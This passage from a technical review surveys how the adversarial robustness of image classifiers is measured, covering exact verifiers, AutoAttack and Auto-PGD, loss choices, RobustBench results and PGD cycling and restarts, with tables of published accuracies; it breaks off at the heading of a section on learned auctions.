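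In one set of tests from the 2026 report, α,β-CROWN checked 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks with certified training, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It could not determine whether the network was robust in 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, or about 5%. Each network's true robust accuracy lies between the share of images proved robust and that share plus the undetermined share.

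| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy, unchanged images | Proved robust | Unsettled | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5–36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6–35.9% |
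| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8–30.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 28.4–32.4% |

At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the verifier determines robust accuracy to within 1.3 points. For the wide network at ε = 2/255, the uncertainty is 14 points, which is larger than most of the differences between defences in earlier sections.

Even an "exact" figure depends on a correct verifier. Anyone can check a reported error by running the network on the input that causes it, but a proof that no error exists is much harder to check. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported an error without a valid input to show for it. α,β-CROWN did so once. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that other software can check.

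### From small networks to large ones

Some of these results should carry over to large networks. PGD missed errors on networks not designed to mask gradients, mainly where the errors lay near the limit of the permitted set. Neither condition depends on the network being small.

The share of breakable images that PGD misses does not vary consistently with network size. On the certified MNIST network that was ten times larger, PGD missed 7% to 8% of these images at ε = 0.1, a lower share than on the smaller network. At ε = 0.3, it missed 34% to 35% on a network of the larger design, compared with 21% for the smaller design. On two CIFAR-10 networks, one with more than 107,000 ReLUs, it missed between 15% and 23%.

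The networks that verifiers can settle are also an unusual sample, because they tend to have few undecided units. A network with no undecided units has scores that are linear across the permitted set, which is the easiest case for a gradient search. PGD may therefore miss more on networks that are too hard to verify. The network with 298 of its 500 units undecided fits this pattern. The verifier could not settle all its images, but it found enough errors to prove that PGD had missed at least 28% of the breakable images at ε = 0.1. This is only one network, though, and its certified training used a different bound from the others.

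Exact verifiers still can't handle the most robust image classifiers. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the certified networks in the last table have a robust accuracy of about 36%, while networks near the top of the RobustBench leaderboard keep more than 66% under attack. No exact verifier has confirmed the higher figures, which are based on searches that failed to find errors and on practical checks of whether those searches were strong enough.

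## AutoAttack: fifty published defences tested again

Most published robust accuracies come from searches that the defence's own developers chose and tuned. In 2020, Croce and Hein checked how reliable these figures were. They combined four attacks into a set called AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers, without adjusting it to any defence.

For 48 of the 49 models without random components, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight.

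### Published figures and new results

The table compares four of the original tests with AutoAttack. Passes are forward-and-backward passes for an image that survives the whole search.

| Network | Original PGD test | Passes per image | Published accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's group, CIFAR-10 | 20 steps, one start | 20 | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Wong's group, CIFAR-10 | 50 steps, ten restarts | 500 | 46.06% | 43.21% |
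| Mądry's group, MNIST | 100 steps, 50 restarts | 5,000 | 89.62% | 88.50% |
| Qin's group, CIFAR-10 | 200 steps, 180 restarts | 36,000 | 52.81% | 52.84% |

AutoAttack takes at most 1,900 gradient steps per image, plus 5,000 forward passes without gradients. The only published figure it did not lower came from a search with about 19 times as many gradient steps. But a longer search did not always give a better estimate. Wong's group used 25 times as many passes as Mądry's group did on CIFAR-10, and both groups' figures were about three points too high.

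AutoAttack also did about as well as a much larger search on the pre-trained CIFAR-10 classifier from the first section. Mosbach's test with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts left that classifier with 52.9% accuracy on 1,000 images. AutoAttack left it with 54.9% on the full test set. The choice of images could easily explain the difference.

The largest drops changed the ranking of defences. Adversarial Interpolation had the highest published accuracy under attack, 68.7%, among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.5%, which put it 17th, well below the 2017 network from Mądry's group. Feature Scattering, the model by Zhang and Wang on which very large PGD steps had worked best, fell from 60.6% to 36.6%. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reports signs of gradient masking in both models.

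Running many attacks had not protected developers from such errors. One defence trained several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, and its developers reported 30.4% robust accuracy at ε = 0.02 after testing it with many attacks. AutoAttack reduced this to 0.0%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) points out that three of these attacks were close variants of PGD, so if one failed, the others probably would too.

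The comparison has some limits. Some of the published figures came from a subset of the test images, and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few models because they could not get the original weights. Several developers did not reply or could not supply a model, and their defences might have done better or worse than the ones tested.

### Why a step count says little

With a fixed step size, a search can stop making progress long before it runs out of steps. Suppose the loss depends on one number and peaks at 0.30. A search that starts at 0 with steps of 0.20 goes to 0.20, then 0.40, then back to 0.20, and keeps alternating. After a thousand steps it is still 0.10 from the peak. Smaller steps would get closer but would make it harder to leave a poor region early in the search.

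Croce and Hein also saw the loss level off on four adversarially trained networks. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss stopped rising after a few steps at all but the smallest step sizes, and those did not end with better results. A 1,000-step test may therefore be little more thorough than a 50-step one.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD, the search that Croce and Hein designed to fix this, starts with large steps and shrinks them when progress slows. The tester chooses only the total number of steps. Each update first computes an ordinary PGD step, then mixes in some of the previous movement:

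$$z^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+\alpha_t\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+0.75\,(z^{t+1}-x^t)+0.25\,(x^t-x^{t-1})\big)$$

The step size αₜ starts at 2ε, the full width of a pixel's permitted range. Suppose the first step moves a pixel from its original value to +ε, and the gradient then changes sign. Ordinary PGD with the same step size would move the pixel to −ε. Auto-PGD moves it to ε − 1.5ε + 0.25ε = −0.25ε. Momentum thus lets the search try values inside the range even when the steps are large.

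At fixed checkpoints, Auto-PGD either halves the step size or leaves it unchanged. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, with a minimum of 6% of the steps. In a 100-step search, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

Auto-PGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of two conditions holds:

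- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. In the first interval, at least 17 of the 22 steps must raise it to avoid a halving.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition detects a search that loops, climbing for three steps and falling back on the fourth. Such a search passes the 75% test without making progress.

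After a halving, the search resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. If every checkpoint triggers a halving, the last step has size ε/128. For ε = 8/255, this means the step size falls from 16 brightness levels to a sixteenth of one level.

Because the checkpoints depend on the total budget, a 1,000-step search spends its first 220 steps at the full step size. Its loss rises more slowly than in a 100-step search but ends higher. On the four networks, Auto-PGD reached a higher loss than fixed-step PGD at every budget Croce and Hein tried, and it almost always produced a lower robust accuracy.

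### How confidence hides the gradient

A better schedule does not help if the loss gives the search no direction. Write z_i for a classifier's logit for class i and p_i for the probability it gives that class. The gradient of cross-entropy for an image with correct label y is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

If the classifier is almost certain of the correct class, every p_i in the sum is close to zero, so the gradient is tiny. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so this does no harm until the gradient rounds to zero, as it did for the overconfident classifier in the first section. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, a correct-class logit 110 above all the others is enough to cause this rounding.

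One model in the re-test had 81.3% accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy lowered this only to 79.7%, while the full AutoAttack lowered it to 40.2%.

An older alternative, the Carlini–Wagner loss, subtracts the correct class's logit from the highest wrong one:

$$\mathrm{CW}=\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y$$

It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, and its gradient does not shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. Its value still depends on the scale of the logits, however, so extreme rescaling could in principle cause trouble again. Croce and Hein therefore divided it by another difference between logits to get the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

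$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\mathrm{CW}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 10, 4 and 2, with the first class correct, cross-entropy is about 0.003, the Carlini–Wagner loss is −6 and the DLR loss is −6/8 = −0.75. If we multiply the logits by 100, cross-entropy and its gradient round to zero and the Carlini–Wagner loss becomes −600, but the DLR loss is still −0.75.

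The denominator also favours images where the top two classes are nearly tied and the third is well behind. This pushes the search towards changing the classifier's decision rather than just lowering its confidence.

### Loss compared with schedule

Croce and Hein tested both changes on 43 models with per-pixel limits, giving every search 100 steps and five restarts. They ran PGD with and without momentum at three step sizes. The table shows average robust accuracy for the PGD version that most often did best and for Auto-PGD.

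| Search | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, steps of ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Changing from PGD to Auto-PGD lowered the average by 0.8 to 1.9 points, depending on the loss. Changing from cross-entropy to either of the other losses lowered it by 4.4 to 5.5 points. A tester using fixed-step PGD on cross-entropy would therefore have gained much more from changing the loss than from changing the schedule.

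A few models account for much of the benefit from changing the loss. One had 85.6% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and less than 1% with either alternative, which is enough to lower the average by about two points. The choice matters less on ordinary adversarially trained networks, where cross-entropy can even be the strongest of the three losses. It gave the lowest accuracy under Auto-PGD for the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group. A tester can't tell in advance which loss will work, so it makes sense to try more than one.

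The two alternative losses, Carlini–Wagner and DLR, left similar accuracy on average under fixed-step PGD, but the Carlini–Wagner loss had worse failures. With the best search for each loss, it left accuracy up to 21 points higher than the DLR loss on a single model, and never more than 5 points lower.

Auto-PGD beat all six versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 35 with the DLR loss. It mostly lost on models where steps of 2ε worked best, such as Feature Scattering. Later researchers have disputed how much of its advantage comes from the schedule.

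### The four attacks

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with two losses, then two attacks that work in other ways. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The table gives the full budget for an image that none of them breaks, and shows how each attack did alone on the 49 deterministic models.

| Attack | Budget per image | Models with accuracy below the published figure | Largest shortfall against the best attack |
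|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 steps | 21 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR loss | 9 targets, 100 steps each | 45 | under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 9 targets, 100 steps each | 39 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 5,000 forward passes | 17 | 70 points |

The targeted DLR attack alone achieves most of AutoAttack's reduction in accuracy. It makes one run towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. On 19 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at ε = 8/255, the full set of attacks lowered accuracy by at most another 0.3 points.

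Targeting each class in turn worked better than restarting an untargeted search five times. Outside MNIST, it reduced accuracy further on 35 of 36 models, by more than 12 points on one of them. Part of this advantage may come from using 900 steps rather than 500.

Cross-entropy remains in the set because it works best on defences with random components. It lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct class as far as possible, so the error is more likely to persist when the random part changes. For these defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and used untargeted losses. Accuracy was lower than published in all nine of their tests, and more than 10 points lower in seven.

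FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and does not depend on the scale of the logits. It approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat, then moves the input towards it. FAB was the strongest single attack on several models with signs of gradient masking, but had no effect on one with abrupt jumps in its outputs.

Square Attack found the most errors on that model because it uses random search, which needs no gradients. It was also the best attack on nearly all the MNIST models. On one of them it lowered accuracy to 88.0%, while the best gradient attack lowered it only to 93.6%.

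### RobustBench

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, turned this kind of re-testing into a permanent public leaderboard. The maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted models themselves. If another attack has produced a lower accuracy, they list that too and use it for the ranking.

The leaderboard accepts only models that a standard attack has a fair chance of testing well. A model must have gradients that are generally not zero, give the same output each time for the same image, and not run an optimization procedure while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much real robustness. The rules make the rankings more reliable, but AutoAttack's good record on the leaderboard is little evidence of how well it tests the kinds of defences they exclude.

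AutoAttack issues a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient attacks. Gradient attacks have more information, so they should normally find the same errors, and such a gap suggests that they are failing.

In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had 73.7% robust accuracy, compared with 59.5% for the best model in the 2020 re-test. The newer model's training data included 300 million additional synthetic images. No entry was newer than 2024, so the leaderboard is no longer a good guide to the newest defences.

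AutoAttack is still widely used. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls testing defences with it "an unwritten rule", and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool. It is less useful for comparing models without robust training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses FGSM and PGD instead, because AutoAttack reduced nearly every such model to less than 10% accuracy.

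Newly trained networks can still have much higher accuracy under fixed-step PGD than under AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that its one-step training method gives 51.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

### Defences on which AutoAttack was too weak

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense", not as the strongest possible search, and its record supports that claim. Of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries on the leaderboard in April 2026, only four had a lowest known accuracy under any attack that was more than half a percentage point below the AutoAttack figure. Some of the other 95 may not have faced a serious attempt to improve on AutoAttack's result.

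Three of those four are existing robust networks with an added component. The table shows these three and a fourth example from the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100. The third column gives the best known accuracy of the original network.

| Added component | Dataset | Without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
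| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the component seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but accuracy under the best known attack was lower with the component than without it. A MeanSparse model would have ranked first on both leaderboards if they had used AutoAttack alone.

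MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's internal features. The stronger attack was still Auto-PGD, but it used a smooth approximation of this operation to compute gradients. The leaderboard's warning did not flag the MeanSparse models, so a tester who relied on the warning would have missed the problem.

The warning did flag the stable neural ODE, which adds a block that solves a differential equation. Testers lowered its accuracy by running Auto-PGD on the original network and trying the resulting images on the modified one. In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized Neural ODE Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2022) traced most of a related network's apparent robustness to solvers that mask the gradients by adjusting their own step size.

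More steps and restarts can also help against such a defence. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports a version of AutoAttack that uses 200 steps and ten restarts for Auto-PGD, and extra restarts for the other attacks. This lowered accuracy by about nine points for a stable neural ODE on a smaller network, but made little difference for the other defences tested.

The fourth CIFAR-10 exception is the model whose outputs jump abruptly. Its layers keep only their largest values and set the rest to zero. Its developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%. Increasing Square Attack from one run to 30 reduced it further to 7.4%, so most of the 18.5% was due to stopping the random search too early.

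### Random components and the wrong objective

Defences with random components can make a search fail even if it computes its gradients correctly. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) examines a defence that picks one of two networks at random for each image. The usual attack maximizes the average of the two networks' losses. If one change to an image fools the first network and a different change fools the second, the average loss may be highest at a compromise between the two changes that fools neither network.

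For one pair of CIFAR-10 networks, PGD on the average loss left 61.1% accuracy, compared with 45.7% for a single adversarially trained network. Dbouk and Shanbhag then used an attack that targets each network in turn and keeps a change only if it does not raise the pair's expected accuracy. This lowered the pair's accuracy to 40.7%, so adding the second network had weakened the defence.

Restarts did not reveal the problem. Accuracy was 62.8% under PGD from one random start and 62.95% with ten restarts. Restarts normally cannot raise measured accuracy, but here they were compared by average loss rather than by errors, so a run with a higher loss could replace one that had made a network misclassify its input.

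AutoAttack works on some random defences and fails badly on others. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports both results for different sets of randomly chosen networks. A larger failure involved a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere", which adds random noise to several resized copies of an image and combines predictions from different layers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on 100 CIFAR-10 images, then built a stronger attack in stages:

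- Plain PGD with 500 steps lowered accuracy to 54.0%.
- Replacing the rule that combines the predictions with a simple average during the search, then trying the images on the real defence, lowered it to 32.6%.
- Averaging gradients over the random noise lowered it to 27.5%.
- More steps, more averaging and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%.

The extra steps in the first stage probably helped by averaging out some of the noise. The largest drop came from the second stage, which ran the search on a version of the defence with more useful gradients.

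Zhang and colleagues corrected their first result because their attack had made changes up to ten times larger than ε. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the bug. A search can overestimate robustness, but it can underestimate it only by leaving the permitted set, so the group now saves the altered images and checks them with a separate program.

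## A thousand steps on robust image models: cycles and diminishing returns

Plain PGD with a fixed step size can stop making progress long before it has used all its steps. Doldo and colleagues ran up to 1,000 steps per test image on 12 robust models from RobustBench: five for ImageNet, four for CIFAR-100 and three for CIFAR-10. They set ε to 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other two, used a step size of ε/4, and started every search at the original image. On most of the models, the search soon began to repeat itself. A tester can detect the repetition and stop early without changing the result.

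### Why a repeated point ends the search

In plain PGD, the current candidate alone determines the next one. If the search returns to a candidate it has already visited, it repeats the same loop until the budget runs out. The tester has already checked every candidate in the loop, and the classifier got them all right, so further steps cannot find an error.

Two pixels are again enough for an example. Let a and b be the changes to them, with ε = 0.100 and steps of 0.025. Suppose that the loss is

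$$L = 2.1 - 20(a-0.2)^2 - 20(b-0.035)^2$$

and that the classifier is wrong where L exceeds 2. The loss peaks at a = 0.2, outside the permitted set. Its highest value inside the set is 1.9, so the image is robust. The search goes as follows:

| Step | Change (a, b) | Signs of the gradient | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.000, 0.000) | +, + | 1.2755 |
| 1 | (0.025, 0.025) | +, + | 1.4855 |
| 2 | (0.050, 0.050) | +, − | 1.6455 |
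| 3 | (0.075, 0.025) | +, + | 1.7855 |
| 4 | (0.100, 0.050) | +, − | 1.8955 |
| 5 | (0.100, 0.025) | +, + | 1.8980 |
| 6 | (0.100, 0.050) | +, − | 1.8955 |

From step 4 onwards, each update pushes the first pixel past its limit and the projection returns it to that limit. The second pixel alternates between 0.025 and 0.050, because each step jumps over its best value, 0.035. Step 6 therefore lands on the same point as step 4. Cycle detection stops the search there, whereas the other 994 steps would alternate between the same two points without it.

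Steps of ε/4 from the original image leave each colour value only nine possible levels, so the search can always return to an image it has already visited. A CIFAR-10 image has 9^3072 combinations of those levels, however, so a repeat within 1,000 steps is not guaranteed. Doldo and colleagues still found that cycles were common, and that they always lay on the boundary of the permitted set. In one two-point cycle on a CIFAR-10 model, successive sign vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.7. The cosine of two sign vectors is 1 − 2f, where f is the share of entries that differ, so about 15% of the signs changed at each step. Roughly 460 colour values were therefore moving back and forth, while the other 2,600 stayed at one end of their range.

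A cycle shows that the run has finished but does not prove that the image is robust. If the classifier in the example failed above 1.899 instead of 2, the change (0.100, 0.035) would cause an error, and this search would step over it every time. A search with smaller steps or another starting point could find it.

The argument also fails if anything besides the current candidate affects the next move. With momentum, the search can pass through the same point in a different direction, so a cycle is guaranteed only if two consecutive points repeat. If the step size changes during the run, as in Auto-PGD, the search can return to an old point and then move somewhere new. If the model has random components, the same point can give a different gradient on each visit.

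### What the long runs found

The table shows six of the 12 models. The savings are relative to a search that already stops at the first error.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy under 1,000 steps | Mean steps before stopping, unbroken images | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 59.3% | 88 | 91% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B-ConvStem | 55.0% | 583 | 42% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 48.2% | 37 | 96% |
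| CIFAR-100 | Improving-EDM | 44.9% | 983 | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carmon | 62.0% | 542 | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 | R18-DDPM | 59.6% | 35 | 96% |

Stopping at cycles saved about 90% or more of the steps on eight of the 12 models, 42% and 46% on two others, and under 2% on the last two, which came from the same paper. Stopping early did not change the measured accuracy of any model.

The search found most errors within a few steps. Among the images it broke, the median was two steps on one model and three on the other 11. These medians exclude the images that the search failed to break, so they give little information about whether those images are robust.

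Doldo and colleagues also tested the seven CIFAR models with a limit of 500 steps. Raising the limit from 500 to 1,000 lowered accuracy by 0.09 and 0.08 percentage points on the two models that rarely cycled, by 0.01 on the Carmon model, and not at all on the other four, for a total of 18 more errors in 70,000 searches. On the two models that rarely cycled, the search kept reaching new points, but hardly any of them caused errors.

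The accuracy levelled off above the best known figure. After 1,000 steps it was within 1 point of the RobustBench result on four of the five ImageNet models, but the gap was up to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 points on CIFAR-100. Doldo and colleagues suggest that plain PGD may give tighter estimates on higher-dimensional data. Other explanations are possible, because they tested only 12 models and used a smaller ε on ImageNet.

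On the Carmon model, changing the objective exposed more errors than adding steps did. A thousand steps of plain search on cross-entropy left 62.01% accuracy. Croce and Hein had reduced the same model to 59.54% with 900 steps, by running Auto-PGD with the DLR loss towards each wrong class in turn. Their attack found about 250 errors that the longer run missed, while doubling the plain search from 500 steps to 1,000 had found one more.

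Accuracy can take more steps to level off when the search is harder. In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) attacked ImageNet models with ε = 16/255, targeting a random wrong class for each image. They reported that most models' accuracy levelled off close to its value at 1,000 steps. They acknowledged that PGD may not be the best attack on their own model, which processes an image in several successive glances.

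### Models without robust training

Short searches can greatly overstate the robustness of ordinary pretrained models. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* tested 42 image encoders, networks that turn an image into features, each with a simple classifier trained on top. The limit on the Euclidean length of the change was small enough that many images survived a ten-step search. With 200 steps, the share of correctly classified images that survived fell from 60.1% to 8.4% on one encoder, ViT-B/16, but by only 2.0 points on another, DINO ViT-S/16. It fell by at least 20 points on 17 of the 42 encoders.

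The ten-step survival rate did not predict these losses, and its rank correlation with the later drop was −0.006. A better predictor was the extra reduction in the correct class's lead over the runner-up from taking ten steps instead of one, divided by the reduction that a linear approximation predicts. The median of this ratio for each encoder had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the later drop. If only 11 encoders had received the longer test, choosing them by this ratio would have found 11 of the 17 fragile ones, while choosing by survival rate would have found five.

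Even 200 steps were too few for some images. When the paper extended the search to 500 steps on five encoders, it broke 27.9% of the surviving images in one group. In that group, the first step had done less than the linear approximation predicted, but later steps had done much more. The early levelling-off on robust models therefore does not justify a short search on other models. However, going from 10 steps to 200 increased the compute for all 42 encoders from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours.

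### Plain PGD compared with Auto-PGD

Doldo and colleagues claim that plain PGD is often a stronger attack than Auto-PGD. They compared the two on the seven CIFAR models, using cross-entropy loss and at most 500 steps per image. In the last column, the search restarts from a new random point whenever it detects a cycle.

| Dataset and model | Auto-PGD | Plain PGD, one start | Plain PGD, restart after each cycle |
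|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Improving-EDM | 56.48% | 45.02% | 45.03% |
| CIFAR-100, Improving-TRADES | 51.01% | 40.30% | 40.33% |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 38.46% | 38.93% | 38.68% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 48.41% | 48.19% | 47.85% |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon | 69.35% | 62.02% | 61.92% |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 70.09% | 59.05% | 58.78% |
| CIFAR-10, R18-DDPM | 58.38% | 59.61% | 59.34% |

Plain PGD gave the lower accuracy on five models, by 7 to 11 points on four of them. The 69.35% that Doldo's group got for the Carmon model is hard to believe. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained this model with 500,000 extra unlabelled images and reported 62.5% in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, using plain PGD. Croce and Hein got 61.74% with a single 100-step run of Auto-PGD and 61.47% with five such runs, which used the same loss and the same total of 500 steps as Doldo's group.

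The lower figure means that Croce and Hein found at least 788 errors that the later run of the same attack missed. Their inputs probably stayed within the limit on ε, because their result for plain PGD with steps of ε/4, 61.86%, closely matches the one from Doldo's group. The later Auto-PGD run most likely had a wrong setting or a software fault. Running the attack first on a model with a published Auto-PGD figure, such as this one, would have revealed the problem.

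This also casts doubt on the three other large gaps, though no other test of those models with the same attack is available here to check them. On the three models where the two attacks roughly agree, Auto-PGD did better on two and plain PGD on one, and no difference exceeded 1.3 points. The claim that plain PGD is often stronger is therefore unproven, but with a suitable step size it came within 0.4 points of Auto-PGD on the Carmon model.

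In the earlier comparison, Croce and Hein gave plain PGD five runs of 100 steps. Doldo's group also fairly points out that a run stuck in a cycle wastes steps that could have been used for new starts.

### Splitting a budget between steps and restarts

The last column of the table shows that restarting after each cycle lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points compared with a single start. On the four models that cycled quickly, 500 steps allowed roughly 11 to 14 starts, which lowered accuracy by 0.25 to 0.34 points. On the two models that rarely cycled, the search had almost no chance to restart, and accuracy rose by one image on one model and three on the other. Extra starts cannot raise accuracy, so the two sets of runs must have differed in some other small way.

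Restarting too early makes the search weaker. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2025) used 100 steps from one start, or divided them among two or five starts, on three CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet models. One start gave the lowest accuracy on all six. Two starts raised it by 0.01 to 0.08 points, and five raised it by 0.23 to 0.46.

With five starts, each run had only 20 steps. On the models from Doldo's group where plain PGD cycled quickly, it took 35 to 98 steps on average to begin repeating itself, so a 20-step run would usually end while it was still reaching new points. This suggests letting each run continue until it cycles or its loss stops rising, then using the remaining steps for new starts.

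How the steps are divided among restarts matters less when runs are longer. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) tested a search that combines each new gradient with the previous search direction. Five starts of 100 steps and one start of 500 steps succeeded almost equally often. The paper concludes that the variety in this search comes from its update rule and does not depend on random starting points.

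These differences are small compared with the effect of changing the objective. On one of the CIFAR-10 models in the 100-step experiment, PGD on cross-entropy left 70.65% accuracy. Replacing cross-entropy with the highest wrong class's probability minus the correct class's probability lowered this to 68.47%, a drop of 2.2 points. Using one start instead of five lowered accuracy on the same model by less than half a point.

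### A thousand restarts

The pre-trained classifier from the first section seems to contradict these results. In the test that Marius Mosbach ran for *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, 1,000 restarts of 100 steps lowered its accuracy from 57.2% to 52.9%.

The main difference is the size of the budget. Mosbach's search could take 100,000 steps per image, 200 times the 500 that Doldo's group allowed. Suppose only 0.3% of starting points lead to a bad input for a given image. Five starts have a 1.5% chance of finding it, 14 starts have a 4% chance, and 1,000 starts have a 95% chance. A tester who compares one start with five therefore learns almost nothing about such images, even with the budget held fixed.

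Croce and Hein's results for the same classifier fit this explanation. Accuracy on the full test set was 57.13% after five starts of plain PGD and 57.00% after five starts of Auto-PGD, so a few restarts did almost nothing. The targeted DLR attack lowered accuracy to 54.94% with 900 steps per image, which shows that the classifier had many more errors to find.

Besides the choice of images, Mosbach's step size or his loss could have contributed to the drop, and the paper's appendix gives neither.

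### Random steps and better starting points

A tester can also randomize the step sizes within a single run. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) gives every pixel its own step size at every update, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2a, with an average of a. This makes a search unlikely to keep jumping between the same two points. It also means that a tester cannot end a run just because the search has returned to an earlier point, since the next move from there could be different.

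They tested the method on the two networks that Mądry's group had released:

| Network | Search | Fixed steps | Random steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 steps | 47.04% | 45.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 steps | 45.29% | 45.20% |
| MNIST | 100 steps | 92.52% | 91.68% |
| MNIST | 500 steps | 91.91% | 91.00% |

Random steps helped most on CIFAR-10 when the budget was small. With 100 steps, the results for random and fixed steps differed by only nine images. Ten restarts of 20 fixed steps reduced accuracy to 45.21%. Random steps matched that with half the computation, and a single run of 100 fixed steps nearly did too. On MNIST, 100 random steps did better than 500 fixed ones, but they did not replace restarts, since 50 restarts of 100 fixed steps had already reduced the same network's accuracy to 89.62%.

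Some of the benefit of random step sizes may come from avoiding a poor fixed one. Chiang and colleagues found that tuning the fixed step size also strengthened plain PGD on CIFAR-10. But on MNIST, random step sizes beat every fixed size they tried in 40-step searches, whatever the average step size.

Better starting points can also make restarts more effective. Random changes to thousands of pixels tend to cancel out, so uniformly random starts can leave a classifier's outputs nearly the same. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) introduces a method for choosing starts that produce more varied outputs. For each restart, the method picks a random direction in logit space, takes steps that move the logits in that direction, and then begins the ordinary search. Two such steps are enough, and each takes about as much computation as a PGD step, so they add 10% to the computation of a 20-step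 run and 2% to that of a 100-step run.

This can make a very large difference when a model's gradients mislead the search, as with the label-smoothed network whose accuracy fell to 0.15% under 20 restarts from varied starting points. On adversarially trained models, the choice of objective may again matter more. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* compared its own attack, which uses a new objective, with the one from *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, which adapts its starting points to the model. With 100 steps each, the attack with the new objective gave lower accuracy on all seven CIFAR-10 models, by 0.5 to 1.4 points on five of them. The rows for the other two list identical figures for the competing attacks, which looks like a copying error.

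## Learned auctions: searching for a bidder's most profitable lie

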